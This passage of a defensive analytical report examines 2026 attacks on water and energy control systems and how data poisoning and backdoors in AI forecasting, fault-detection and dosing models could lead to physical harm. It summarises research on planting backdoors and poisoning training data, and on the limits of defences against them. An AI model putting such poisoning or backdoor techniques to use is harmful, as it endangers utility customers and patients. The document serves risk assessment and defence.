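The known scale of the attacks grew over the following month. CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems* (2026) put the number of affected community systems in Minnesota at more than 30. In August, CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (2026) reported attacks in at least 12 states. Later that month, CISA gave the first federal count in a statement quoted in Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* (2026), saying that attackers had targeted more than 100 internet-exposed systems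 in July. The headline of SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) gives this as over 100 utilities, but one utility can have several exposed systems. CISA also counted the systems attackers targeted, whether or not they disrupted them.

*AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports limited disruption, mainly changes in local water pressure and precautionary advice to boil water. Neither of the federal notices of 30 July mentions any injuries.

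### Who attacked the water systems

Neither notice names a culprit. The unnamed officials who spoke to CBS News only suspected a link to Iran-backed hackers. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* (2026) still called the attribution uncertain after CISA published its count. The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* (2026) cites a CNBC report that CISA, the FBI and the EPA had blamed Iran, though the agencies' notices do not.

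The confusion may come from a second, overlapping campaign that the US government did attribute. The FBI and other agencies published *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* in April 2026 and updated it on 22 July, days before the wave of attacks on water systems.

At one American victim, intruders changed a controller's program to disable the safety shutdown and alarm functions, so unsafe conditions could develop without alerting the operators, according to IOActive's *Iranian-Affiliated Actors Expand PLC Targeting to Siemens and Schneider Electric* (2026). Paganini (2026), in *Iran-Linked Actors Breach Are Targeting US Water and Energy Control Systems*, adds that the intruders can alter what operators see on their screens. A utility might not notice a disabled alarm until it needed one, though it would quickly notice being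 locked out of a pump.

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, has since attributed a sustained campaign against water and energy organisations in the US and Britain to a group called CyberAv3ngers. In *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), published on 30 November, the researchers say that the group used to deface control-room displays and now manipulates safety controls. Geller (2026), in *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities*, published on 4 December, describes the group as the same hackers who attacked American water utilities earlier, and notes that government and private experts have linked them to Iran.

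US officials accuse CyberAv3ngers of similar attacks in 2023 that compromised at least 75 devices, according to The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026). Iranian involvement in the July attacks is therefore likely, though the federal notices don't establish it. If the hackers were working for the Revolutionary Guard, which the US lists as a terrorist organisation, the attacks would still have been a state operation. None of this evidence points to a jihadist group or a lone extremist.

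### The August advisory on AI-generated scripts

On 19 August 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, FBI, Department of Energy (DOE) and EPA warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (advisory AA26-231A) that attackers were using AI to write scripts for breaking into Siemens controllers. The attackers disguised these scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. They looked for controllers that were exposed to the internet and either out of date or poorly protected, mostly in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial buildings.

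The agencies believe that the attackers were mainly testing their scripts on particular controllers and learning how the plants worked, probably to prepare for disruption later. The advisory reports no physical damage from the scripts and gives no number of victims. In *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026), Brian Proctor, the chief executive of Frenos, describes the activity as the first half of an operation whose second half takes little effort. Frenos has a commercial interest in such warnings, but the agencies reached a similar view.

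Some press coverage conflates this advisory with the July attacks. Sabin wrote that the device in the advisory played a key role in the attacks on water systems, but the FBI and EPA said in July that they had seen those attacks only on another manufacturer's controllers. Their notice doesn't mention AI. The same people may be behind both the July attacks and the activity in the advisory. According to The Next Web, Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber analyst, told The Register that the August activity looked like a continuation of earlier work by suspected Iranian hackers. Greig notes that the advisory doesn't attribute the activity to anyone. There is no public evidence that AI-written scripts caused the flooding or the boil-water notices.

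Under the US government's scheme for sorting AI risks, these scripts count as an attack using AI, because the target is a controller. They are still relevant to what terrorists could do because, according to the agencies, AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time that such tools require. Experts told Sabin that hackers once had to obtain the equipment or study its manuals before they could attack it. A controller is easier to access when it is exposed to the internet with a weak password, and in such cases a terrorist group with one moderately skilled member could benefit from AI as much as a state does.

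### The shutdown of a British power plant

On 22 August the Telegraph reported that hackers affiliated with the Iranian regime had shut down a British power plant for four days in July. Several other outlets covered the story over the next few days, but SecurityWeek (2026) points out that the BBC, the Guardian and the Financial Times relied largely on the Telegraph's account, so their stories add little independent confirmation.

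A government spokesperson acknowledged an incident at a "small-scale energy generator" and said that the wider energy system was never at risk. Michael Shanks, the energy minister, wrote that nobody had lost power but, according to The Jerusalem Post, did not comment on who was responsible or on when and where it happened. The four-day figure and the Iranian link come from the Telegraph, not the government. Cybersecurity Dive reports that officials confirmed an attack linked to Iran, but the officials it quotes confirm only the incident.

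The Financial Times called the plant a peaker plant, a type that usually runs for only a few hours a week, for example when there is little wind. A government source told the Telegraph that its output was "less than a rounding error" compared with the grid's capacity and that it was well below the size at which operators must report cyber incidents. The Irish Times understood that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received no reports of outages from regulated power stations. The reporting threshold would explain this, and it also means that official figures could miss other attacks on small plants.

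Officials have not said how the attackers got in or whether they tampered with any controllers. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin he had medium confidence that the same attackers were behind the American and British incidents. The hacker group APT Iran denied on Telegram that Iran had targeted Britain, but its denial is weak evidence either way. Unit 42's finding that CyberAv3ngers had targeted British energy organisations makes an Iranian role more plausible, but the government has not formally blamed anyone.

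### Why an intruder might still attack the model

The reports on the American attacks describe controllers as the target, not AI models, and the accounts of the British shutdown don't mention an AI model. This fits an argument that security researchers have made for some years. Smith and Ingram write that ordinary cyber-attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical attacks on the model. Some mathematical attacks that succeed in the laboratory fail outside it, and many rely on calculating how each small change to an input would alter the output, which real attackers may be unable to do. An intruder who can change the forecast on its way to the control room doesn't need that calculation.

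Smith and Ingram limit the comparison to attackers who already have access. It is fair for someone inside the network, but it has little bearing on an outsider who can only publish false web pages.

An intruder with access to a deployed system doesn't need mathematics to attack its AI, and may not need to attack the AI at all. Someone who can stop a pump has little reason to manipulate the software that recommends when to run it. Manipulating the model can also fail in more ways, because the forecast has to be wrong enough to matter and staff have to follow it. The July attackers caused floods and boil-water notices by changing passwords. Such visible effects also suit a group that wants publicity.

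An attacker who wants a delayed effect might choose poisoning over intrusion. Someone about to lose access, such as a departing employee, could corrupt the retraining records and be gone before the next model goes into use. Changing a controller's program can also have a delayed effect, but the change is easier to detect than poisoning.

Pleasants (2026), a US Army Reserve officer, stresses concealment above other reasons in *When AI Turns Against the Machine*. He argues that attackers can deny corrupting a model because its errors look like a software defect, and that the model can go on failing for months without an alert. A model shared by many organisations would also spread the damage. His main example is Sandworm, a Russian military hacking unit that cut power in Ukraine in October 2022 during a missile attack. But by his own account, Sandworm tripped circuit breakers through the grid's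 management software while the operators' screens showed nothing obviously wrong, so it hid its work without corrupting an AI model. He later contradicts this account, writing that Sandworm did not tamper with the grid in real time and that data poisoning works "identically".

The case of the American victim whose alarms stopped working supports the same conclusion, since those intruders also achieved concealment at the controller. Intruders seeking concealment have reason to deceive an AI model when it monitors the plant independently. A fault detector that receives readings from sensors the compromised controller doesn't handle might detect the danger that the disabled alarm should have reported, so the intruder would have to deceive the detector as well. States may value such concealment more than terrorists do, although a terrorist group might want it for a few hours while a dangerous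 condition developed.

Limited access is perhaps a better reason to tamper with a forecast. An intruder may control a utility's office computers but have no route to the pumps. By changing the demand forecast, which passes from the office network to the plant network, the intruder could influence equipment they can't otherwise reach, because the utility's own staff or software would give the harmful command. Few attackers will need to do this as long as they can find controllers on the open internet. If utilities disconnect those controllers, as the agencies have urged, forecasts and other data that must still pass between the office and the plant will become relatively more attractive targets.

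## How a wrong output becomes physical harm

A false demand forecast can empty a water tank only if a person or an automated system acts on it. For anyone to lose service or get hurt, that action must also put equipment into a dangerous state, and the protections around the equipment must fail or run out. An attacker who corrupts a model needs all of these steps to happen, whereas the intruders who disrupted American water systems in 2026 avoided the early ones by reaching the controllers directly.

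### From a low forecast to an empty tank

Suppose the water utility's poisoned model forecasts demand of 44 units an hour on a hot day when customers will use 50, the same 12% error as in the earlier example. Software can check the forecast against a plausible range, such as demand on other hot days. This check would reject a forecast of 20 units but might accept 44, because demand varies from one hot day to the next.

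An operator may then review the pumping schedule. Experienced operators know that heat raises demand, so they might question a low figure, but they are much less likely to if an attacker has also falsified the temperature on their screen. A check protects the utility only if it uses information that the attacker has not corrupted.

If the operator accepts the schedule, the pumps deliver 44 units an hour while customers draw 50. A tank that starts the day with 48 units loses 6 an hour and would be empty after eight hours. Many tanks have a level switch that starts a standby pump when the water falls to a set mark, regardless of the forecast. If the mark is at 12 units, the pump starts after six hours and customers notice nothing. If the switch fails, staff have two hours to start the pump by hand or open a connection to a neighbouring district.

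Doubling the error would empty the tank in four hours and leave staff only one hour after the switch failed, but a forecast of 38 is also more likely to look wrong from the start.

Engineers also install interlocks, which block a dangerous action or stop equipment regardless of the controller's commands. Some are purely physical. A relief valve opens when the pressure overcomes its spring, and a fuse melts when the current is too high, so a false forecast cannot prevent either from working. An interlock programmed into a PLC is weaker because an intruder who can change the program can remove it, which is how one American victim lost its safety shutdown.

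Manual operation is often the last barrier, and it requires enough trained people. A utility with six technicians could run a few pumping stations by hand for days, but not two hundred.

### Advisory systems and closed loops

An advisory system leaves time for human review, but the review tends to weaken as the system proves reliable. After three years of good forecasts, an operator has little reason to spend ten minutes checking today's. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight partner agencies, warns that operators who rely too heavily on AI can miss safety information that the AI misses, and can lose the skills needed to run equipment without it.

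In a closed loop, nobody reviews each command, so harm can develop as fast as the equipment responds. Accurate measurements can help the loop correct its errors. If it receives the tank's true level, it can pump more as the water falls, even when the demand forecast is too low. If the level reading is also false, the error continues until a person intervenes or the system reaches a physical limit.

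On its page *AI for critical infrastructure*, the security company Kaspersky calls for a procedure that transfers control from an AI system to a person or a non-AI algorithm. The algorithm is usually the better choice when seconds matter, because a person who has only been watching must first work out what state the plant is in.

Limits built into the software can also contain a poisoned model. *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality* (Agah, Li and Mohammadi, 2025) tested three AI methods for scheduling power stations. Each method searches for the cheapest combination of generator outputs that meets demand without overloading a line. The first penalises broken limits during training, the second corrects its answer in a fixed number of steps, and the third converts every answer into a schedule that obeys the limits.

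The researchers trained the methods on 200 simulated examples from a standard test grid. Their attacker knew the data and roughly how the models worked, and could change each demand figure by up to 75%. After poisoning, the average cost error rose from 11% to 220% for the method with penalties and from 2% to 277% for the one with corrections. Both also produced schedules that broke the grid's limits. The method with built-in limits never did, and its cost error rose only from 4% to 11%.

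A real utility might well notice a change as large as 75% in its demand records. Built-in limits guarantee a workable schedule only for the demand figures the model receives. If those figures are false, the schedule may meet every limit and still leave the grid short of power.

According to CISA, operators typically use predictive models near the equipment and language models in business networks. A few modern PLCs run small predictive models themselves. The AI that could most directly cause physical harm therefore mostly learns from private readings, which an outsider cannot poison by publishing web pages.

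### Missed alarms and false alarms

A missed alarm removes a protection but causes no damage until something else goes wrong. For example, a detector poisoned to ignore overheating causes no damage until a pump overheats. An attacker can wait for such a fault, but must cause one to do harm on a particular day.

A false alarm can do harm directly by making staff shut down a healthy plant. Frequent false alarms can also wear staff out. A detector that checks a plant every minute and wrongly reports a problem 0.1% of the time produces between one and two false alarms a day. If poisoning raises that rate to 2%, staff get about 29 a day and will probably start ignoring alarms, including real ones. CISA lists unnecessary downtime and distracted operators among the risks of AI alarm errors.

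Public health agencies face both problems when they use AI to look for outbreaks in social media posts or web searches. Hershkovitz calls faking an outbreak "cry wolf" and concealing a real one "hide the wolf". Laboratory tests and doctors' reports would usually expose either error, though perhaps not for days.

*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) measured how poisoning affects alarms in water treatment. The researchers used recordings of normal operation and deliberate attacks at a research plant called SWaT. They trained eleven detectors to recognise normal operation, then added attack readings to the supposedly normal training data. They assumed that the attacker could alter the training data and knew in general how the detectors worked, but could not change the data used to set alarm thresholds or test the detectors.

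The researchers scored each detector with F1, which is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision (the share of alarms that are genuine) and R is recall (the share of attacks detected). A perfect detector scores 1. The best one on clean data, a neural network that examines 30 readings at a time, scored 0.881. Adding attack readings equal to 1% of the clean training data cut its score to 0.440. Three other detectors fell from scores of 0.848–0.876 to 0.305–0.398. Each of those three missed roughly 70% or more of the attack readings in at least one test.

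Four simpler detectors lost less than 0.07 in every test, but they were worse to begin with. One of the most stable missed 42% of attack readings even without poisoning, while the best of the fragile ones missed only 14%. A utility that chose its detector by accuracy on clean data could easily pick one that fails under a small amount of poisoning. Adding random noise to normal readings had little effect on any of the detectors.

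This test probably favoured the attacker. For most of the detectors, the researchers split the recordings at random, so readings taken moments apart could end up in both the training and test data. The injected readings may therefore have closely resembled the attacks that the detectors later had to find. A real attacker could achieve this resemblance only by knowing beforehand what the sabotage would look like in the data, as an insider planning a particular act might.

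A detector can also report a real fault in the wrong place. *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jean and Kuniyilh, 2026) describes this as a separate goal for attackers, alongside suppressing alarms and raising false ones. Sending a repair crew to the wrong substation wastes time while the fault continues.

Their experiment tested an attack that suppresses alarms. They simulated high and low voltages on a standard test network and gave the attacker partial knowledge of the model, some influence over its training and control of some of the devices that supply its data. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the model began to classify faults carrying the trigger as normal, and poisoning more of the data made the attack more effective. The poisoned model was 84% accurate on clean data, compared with 87% for an unpoisoned model. An engineer with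 no unpoisoned model for comparison might not find 84% suspicious.

Even a genuine alarm can lead to a harmful response. When a grid is at risk of failing, operators may disconnect some customers to keep power on for the rest, which is called load shedding. *Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids* (2025) simulated two attacks on a small test grid and disconnected the same area in response to each. The grid recovered from one attack, but the disconnection made the other worse. A detector that correctly reports an attack but misidentifies its type could lead staff to respond in a way that adds to the damage.

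### The chain in five sectors

There is no public record of terrorists causing harm through a corrupted AI model in any of these sectors. The worst credible errors in the table are judgements about what could get past routine checks, based on how engineers usually build such systems.

| Sector | AI function | Worst credible error | Barrier most likely to hold | How fast harm would appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
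| Electricity | Forecasting demand and solar output, finding faults | Too little power available for the evening peak | Reserve generators and automatic protection | Hours for a bad schedule, seconds once reserves run out |
| Water | Forecasting demand, monitoring treatment, finding faults | A missed alarm while treatment fails | Physical limits on chemical dosing, stored water | Hours to days |
| Transport | Timing traffic signals, monitoring flights, steering vehicles | A vehicle that fails to recognise an obstacle | Emergency braking for vehicles, signal interlocks for junctions and railways | Seconds for a vehicle, minutes to hours for congestion |
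| Health care | Suggesting doses, ranking patients by urgency | Dangerous doses for many patients | A clinician's review, blood tests | Minutes in an emergency department, days for many medicines |
| Communications | Sharing out radio capacity, balancing traffic, saving energy | Overloaded or inactive masts during an emergency | Fixed settings, coverage from other masts | Seconds to minutes |

The experiments on these systems all used recorded or simulated data. They measured wrong predictions, costs and broken limits, but no damaged equipment, interrupted supply or injury.

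### Power grids

A power grid must match supply to demand from second to second, so an error in live control can cause harm faster than almost anywhere else. Forecasting errors act more slowly. Operators schedule generators hours ahead and keep some in reserve. A bad forecast uses up that reserve first, and customers lose power only if the error is larger than the reserve or if something else fails while the reserve is low.

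In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a model that forecasts local energy resources such as solar power. They used a public dataset with readings every 15 minutes and ran the resulting schedules on four simulated networks. Their attacker could poison the training data and later place the trigger in the model's inputs. The attacker could also see the results of forecasting and scheduling, but did not know the model's design or parameters.

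In the most complex task, which included batteries and electric cars, the backdoor raised the average cost of operation to 27.8% above the best possible result, compared with 3.1% for a model without the backdoor. This cost includes voltage problems and inconvenience to car owners. Voltages went outside the permitted range of 5% either side of normal in 0.48% of cases, compared with 0.14% without the backdoor. When the trigger was absent, the backdoored model's forecasts were nearly as accurate as the other model's, with a mean squared error of 0.050 instead of 0.046 on one network.

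In one example, the triggered model forecast too much solar power. The scheduling program then charged the batteries too little before the evening, so the network had to buy electricity at peak prices and interrupt car charging. The settings of two devices that regulate voltage, a transformer and a bank of capacitors, did not change.

The severity of the error depended on whether the network could restrict car charging in real time. If it could, the error cost money and annoyed drivers. Otherwise, the scheduling program found no solution that kept the network within its limits. Chen and colleagues describe this as a severe security failure, but it would not necessarily cause a blackout, because a real operator could call on reserves or disconnect some customers, and automatic protection would isolate overloaded equipment.

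Grids have much less room for error after a blackout, when operators reconnect customers in stages and need to know how much power each group will use. In *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025) simulated this process on a network divided into four small grids. Their attacker could query the forecasting model and falsify some of its weather inputs, but did not poison its training data.

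Altering four weather figures left 81% of the demand in one small grid without power. In another, altering six figures left 22% unrestored. A third grid lost about 1%, and the fourth recovered completely.

Spare capacity explains much of the difference. In the worst-affected grid, an error of 21 kilowatts (kW) did no harm during the first stage of reconnection, because the power sources that keep the grid stable still had room to adjust. In the second stage, the plan was based on a demand of 2,822 kW, but the true figure was 2,844 kW. The sources could not increase their output quickly enough to cover this error of less than 1%. The simulation did not include an operator who could reconnect fewer customers and try again, so it probably overstates how long people would wait for power.

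### Water, transport and communications

Stored water gives a utility hours to correct a bad forecast, but it helps less when the water itself is unsafe. Suppose a model that controls disinfection adds too little chlorine and a poisoned detector fails to report it. Laboratory tests for bacteria typically take about a day, and people may have drunk the water by then. A separate chlorine sensor with its own alarm would be much faster, provided the attacker had not reached it too. Gradual changes are harder to spot. *AquaSense-ICS* (2026), which describes a dataset for detecting attacks on water systems, lists slow drift among the ways to manipulate sensor readings silently.

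Overdosing is easier to prevent by physical means. A dosing pump has a maximum hourly output, and some plants feed it from a tank that holds only about a day's supply. Even if the model sets the dose at ten times the normal level, the equipment may be unable to deliver it.

Transport has some of the strongest interlocks. An AI system may set how long each traffic light stays green, but a separate device in the roadside cabinet switches the junction to flashing lights or turns the signals off if conflicting directions get a green light together. Railway interlocking similarly prevents two trains from being given conflicting routes. Corrupting the AI could cause serious congestion and delay ambulances, but would be unlikely to cause a collision on its own.

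Vehicles that steer themselves have less protection, because an obstacle may be only a second or two away. A separate emergency braking system helps if it uses different sensors or software. In aviation, Hershkovitz warns that poisoning could make detectors miss suspicious patterns in the positions that aircraft broadcast. The result would only be a missed alarm, so an attacker would need a second attack to cause harm, and that attack would have to get past controllers, radar, pilots and onboard collision-avoidance equipment.

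Mobile networks use AI to share out radio capacity, spread traffic between masts and save energy. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains how poisoning could degrade these functions for a long time without raising suspicion. But the experiment used a standard set of small images, not network data, so the results do not show how many calls would fail.

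Operators who lose confidence in a network's AI can return the network to fixed settings, which are less efficient but still allow calls. Coverage from nearby masts often overlaps, and in many countries a phone can make an emergency call through a rival operator's network. The danger is greatest when a bombing or natural disaster has already filled the network with calls.

### Altered warfarin doses

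In the best-known medical experiment, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018, *Manipulating Machine Learning*) poisoned models that predict a patient's dose of warfarin from details such as age, genes and other medicines. Warfarin prevents blood clots, so too little can allow one to form, while too much can cause dangerous bleeding. The researchers used 1,400 records from a dataset of 5,700 patients. In their main tests, the attacker knew the training data and the model, but attacks built with substitute records generally worked about as well.

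When false records made up 20% of the training data, half of the doses predicted by LASSO, a common type of linear model, changed by at least 139%. Three quarters changed by at least 93%, and a tenth by at least 359%. Without the false records, the model's median prediction was 30 milligrams a week, which a 139% increase would raise to about 72. A dose cannot fall by more than 100%, so any usable prediction that changed by more than that is an overdose.

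The paper's table of results shows that these figures are percentiles, so 139% is the median change, not the mean. Secondary accounts vary, perhaps because the paper describes some of the figures as averages. The attack was indiscriminate and added a large share of false records, although Hershkovitz presents it as evidence of what "small, targeted changes" can do. At a poisoning rate of 8%, the median change was still 75%.

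*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) examined how false training records affect predicted warfarin doses. When these records made up 2% of the data, the number of patients with an acceptable predicted dose fell by up to 22%.

Nobody received a dose in either study. A doctor or pharmacist would probably question a prescription for more than twice the usual amount, and regular blood tests show how quickly a patient's blood clots. Warfarin takes days to have its full effect, so there is usually time to correct the dose. These safeguards are less useful against moderate errors in new patients, whose doctors have no earlier dose for comparison. A pump that adjusts a fast-acting drug automatically would leave much less time to correct an error, and its built-in maximum dose would matter more than a doctor's review.

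### Shared models and cascades

Forecasting errors at different utilities normally cancel out in part, and neighbours can help each other. If ten power companies each have a typical error of 30 megawatts (MW), and the errors are independent, the typical error for the group is √10 × 30, or about 95 MW. If all ten buy the same poisoned model and it underestimates demand by 30 MW at each, the total error is 300 MW. Reserves planned for independent errors could be too small, and every neighbour would be short of power at the same time.

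Hershkovitz calls this a "one-to-many" risk and gives the example of vehicles that send driving data to a central model. A few compromised vehicles could upload false data, and the next update would carry the resulting errors to the whole fleet.

Attackers have already broken into at least one company that supplies forecasts to multiple customers. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) mentions a 2018 cyber-attack on a major US provider of electricity demand forecasts, although the break-in alone doesn't mean the attackers falsified its forecasts. Such a company can be a more attractive target than any of its customers.

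Customers of the same supplier won't necessarily fail together. They may fine-tune the model on their own records and retrain it on different dates, and a backdoor's trigger may appear at only one of them. A supplier that discovers the problem can also warn them all at once. But if it withdraws the model, all its customers lose their forecasts on the same day, including those that no longer have staff who can plan without them.

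Failures also spread between sectors, usually after a delay. A power cut stops electric water pumps, though tanks may supply customers for some hours. Mobile masts often have batteries that last for hours, and hospitals have generators with fuel that may last for days. Each backup gives engineers time to restore power before the next service fails.

The dependencies can also slow the recovery. Repair crews need phones to coordinate reconnecting a grid, so a blackout that outlasts the phone masts' batteries becomes harder to end. Errors like those Chao and colleagues simulated during reconnection would matter most then. There is no public record of a corrupted AI model starting such a cascade, but an attacker could use a corrupted model to prolong a failure that began with a storm or a bomb.

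### Fear and loss of trust

Terrorists want to intimidate, so an attack can serve their purpose even if every physical barrier holds. People who believe that someone has tampered with their water may refuse to drink it even after tests show it is safe. Patients who distrust a hospital's software may delay treatment, and the delay can injure them just as a wrong dose can, even if their distrust is mistaken.

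Hershkovitz argues that people blame institutions rather than algorithms when digital services become unreliable, and that doubts about AI slow down the officials who depend on it. Both claims are plausible, but the memorandum does not measure either effect. Repeated failures during a heatwave could badly damage public trust, though a single bad forecast might have little effect.

One objection is that a hidden data error doesn't frighten anyone. Customers who lose water on a hot day will probably blame old pipes or bad management, so a terrorist group gets no publicity unless someone discovers the attack or the group claims it.

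If the group claims the attack, it warns engineers to stop using the model and search the data, and so gives up most of its chance to cause further physical harm. The public may also doubt the claim if nothing visible has happened.

A claim that a water utility's model contains a dormant backdoor would be unusually hard to disprove, even if it were false. The utility could show within a day or two that its water is safe, but it might never be able to show that the model has no backdoor. If staff can run the pumps without the model, they can switch it off and publish independent water tests while engineers investigate. Otherwise, the utility has to keep using the model and ask its customers to trust it.

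## What defences can and cannot do

A utility may never be able to prove that its model has no backdoor, but defences before and during training can make one less likely, and defences in operation can limit the damage it could do. No single layer of defence reliably prevents poisoning, according to Hershkovitz. An operator that buys finished models may control little except how it uses them.

### Provenance and signed data

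Provenance is a verifiable record of where data came from and who changed it. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends keeping this record in a ledger that people can add to but not edit.

Suppose the water utility adds a batch of readings to its archive every night, and its software calculates a hash from the new batch and the previous night's hash. Changing a reading from last March would then change that night's hash and every later one, so anyone who holds a recent hash outside the archive could detect the change. A digital signature also shows who approved the data, because only the holder of a secret key can produce it. Under the guidance, whoever revises a record signs the revision, and engineers check the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, they stop training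 and audit the whole database.

These measures would expose an intruder who edits old records without a signing key, but they don't help if a reading was already false when it arrived. Many older meters can't sign anything, so the first signature comes from the computer that collects their readings, and a reading altered before that point gets a valid signature. An insider whose job includes revising records can also sign false ones, though the ledger will record that person's name. The main burdens are storing old versions and managing keys, including cancelling the keys of staff who leave. The NSA gives no figures for how much poisoning this prevents.

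NSA advises customers who use outside data or models to ask suppliers to certify that they know of no compromised data, but a supplier may be unaware of a compromise. Data crawled from the web has no trusted original to compare it with, so the guidance suggests, for example, accepting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many websites. That would stop someone who has bought one expired domain, but not a network like Pravda, which can publish the same claim on more than a hundred sites. NSA calls filtering at this scale "a best-effort endeavor" and advises organisations that can't vet web-crawled data not to use it.

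### Screening out suspicious records

Screening removes suspicious records before training. A simple program can reject records that are too far from the average. If genuine hot hours average 50 units with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 4, a limit of three standard deviations rejects anything below 38 or above 62. This would catch the false records of 20 units in the earlier example but miss false records of 44.

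The limits have to come from data that the attacker hasn't touched. If 20 of the 100 records in the archive are false and read 20 units, the average falls to 44 and the standard deviation rises to about 12.5. The lower limit is then about 6, so every false record passes.

Stricter limits catch more poisoned records but also discard more genuine ones. If readings follow a normal distribution, a limit of three standard deviations rejects about one genuine record in 370, and a limit of two rejects about one in 22. The rejected genuine records come from extreme events, such as heatwaves and burst mains, which are already rare in the training data.

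Screening works badly against data that an attacker has made to look valid. In the Poison Fountain tests, a filter accepted nearly all of the poisoned code. The NSA's rule of thumb is that gradual changes are more likely to be natural drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. That may be right on average, but a patient attacker can imitate drift. If false records fell a further quarter of a percentage point below the truth each week, they would reach the 12% error of the earlier example in 48 weeks without any sudden change. Comparing the archive with customers' bills could reveal this if the bills come from separate readings.

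### Robust training

In ordinary training, a record's pull on the forecast grows with its distance from the forecast, which is how 20 false records lowered it from 50 to 44. Robust estimation limits that pull. If no record can pull harder than it would from 5 units away, the 20 false records exert a total pull of 100, and the 80 genuine ones balance it once the forecast has fallen by 1.25, to 48.75. This reduces the error from 12% to 2.5%. The median of the records would be exactly 50.

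Jagielski and colleagues, who attacked the warfarin models, also proposed a defence called TRIM. It fits the model to the records with the smallest errors, sets the rest aside and repeats until the selection stops changing. The engineer has to estimate how many records are false. If the estimate is too low, some false records stay in, and if it is too high, TRIM discards genuine ones.

Robust estimation assumes that most of the relevant records are genuine, so an insider who falsified the records for 60 of the 100 hot hours would control the median. Limiting each record's influence also fails against the backdoor in the earlier example, because no genuine record contains the trigger and so none counteracts the false rule.

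NSA also suggests adding more genuine data, or slightly varied copies of it, so that the model "forgets" the poison. This works when genuine and false records contradict each other. But Souly and colleagues later found that training on far more clean text did not stop a backdoor from forming, so utilities shouldn't rely on this method against backdoors.

### Training on separate portions and voting

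Another defence, deep partition aggregation, divides the training data into portions, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions by vote. A formula assigns each example to a portion using only that example's content. Adding a false example therefore doesn't move any other example, so it affects only one model and changes at most one vote.

Suppose a power company trains 15 models to classify photographs of insulators, each on a separate part of the training data. For one photograph, 12 models vote "cracked" and three vote "sound". An attacker who added four false examples to the training data could change at most four votes, so "cracked" would still win by eight to seven, but a fifth false example could reverse the result.

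If the winning answer has a votes and the runner-up has b, the result is safe against any number of added examples smaller than (a − b)/2. Each changed vote can move from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by at most two. This guarantee holds however the attacker designs the examples. Altering an existing example can count as two changes, because the altered version may fall in a different portion.

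A demand forecast is a number, so the utility would take the median of the 15 forecasts instead of a vote. If the attacker has corrupted at most seven models, the median must lie within the range of the other models' forecasts.

Losada and colleagues tested the voting method on a standard set of 60,000 small images. With 15 portions, accuracy stayed at around 80%. The attack made the system misclassify less than 1% of its targets when up to 15% of the data was poisoned, but 28% when 40% was poisoned.

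The guarantee doesn't explain most of this success. Even a unanimous vote among 15 models is certain to survive only seven added examples, whereas poisoning 5% of the 50,000 training images alters 2,500, enough to reach every portion. Voting worked against one attack, and a different attack might do better.

Using more portions strengthens the guarantee but weakens the models. A unanimous vote among 500 models would be safe against 249 added examples. But when Losada and colleagues used 500 portions, accuracy dropped to about 50%, so unanimous votes would be rare. Energy use also rose by more than 10%. The researchers warn that some mobile network functions need answers too quickly for a method that consults many models.

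A utility could train 15 small forecasting models, but splitting 100 hours of hot-weather data among them would give each only six or seven hours. Training even 15 full copies of a large language model is impractical. The guarantee also disappears if all the models start from the same poisoned pre-trained model, or if an intruder can rewrite the whole archive. Voting is most useful when the attacker, such as one dishonest worker at a labelling contractor, can add only a few examples.

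### Searching a finished model for backdoors

Some searches work backwards from the model's answers to a possible trigger. For the insulator model, a program would look for the smallest mark that makes the model label every photograph "sound", then do the same for "cracked". If changing a few pixels is enough for "sound" but "cracked" requires changing half the picture, the model may have a backdoor.

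Some tools search for triggers separately for each answer a model can give. A model with two possible answers requires two searches, but a language model can write almost anything, so the search has no natural end. Other tools check inputs for triggers while the model is running, which delays every answer.

Li and colleagues write that defences of this kind typically need access to the model's parameters and a small set of clean examples. A utility that uses a supplier's model over the internet doesn't have that access. Hershkovitz adds that audits of finished models are expensive and can miss small, well-placed distortions.

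Later training or compression can activate a dormant backdoor, so engineers should test the exact version they will use. Even then, a clean result is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

### Retraining and removing learned behaviour

Retraining on clean records is the most dependable repair for a small model. Engineers could retrain a demand-forecasting model in hours, but they would first have to find clean records. If a utility keeps 30 nightly backups and the tampering began six months ago, every backup contains false data. A signed ledger of revisions would let engineers remove only those made by a suspect account. Otherwise, they might have to go back to a much older archive and lose genuine records of recent changes, such as a new housing estate.

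Usually only the developer of a large language model can retrain it from the start, and doing so is very expensive. The alternatives modify the finished model. Pruning removes artificial neurons that seem to serve the backdoor, and unlearning adjusts the parameters to cancel the effect of particular training examples. Hershkovitz considers such methods immature and costly.

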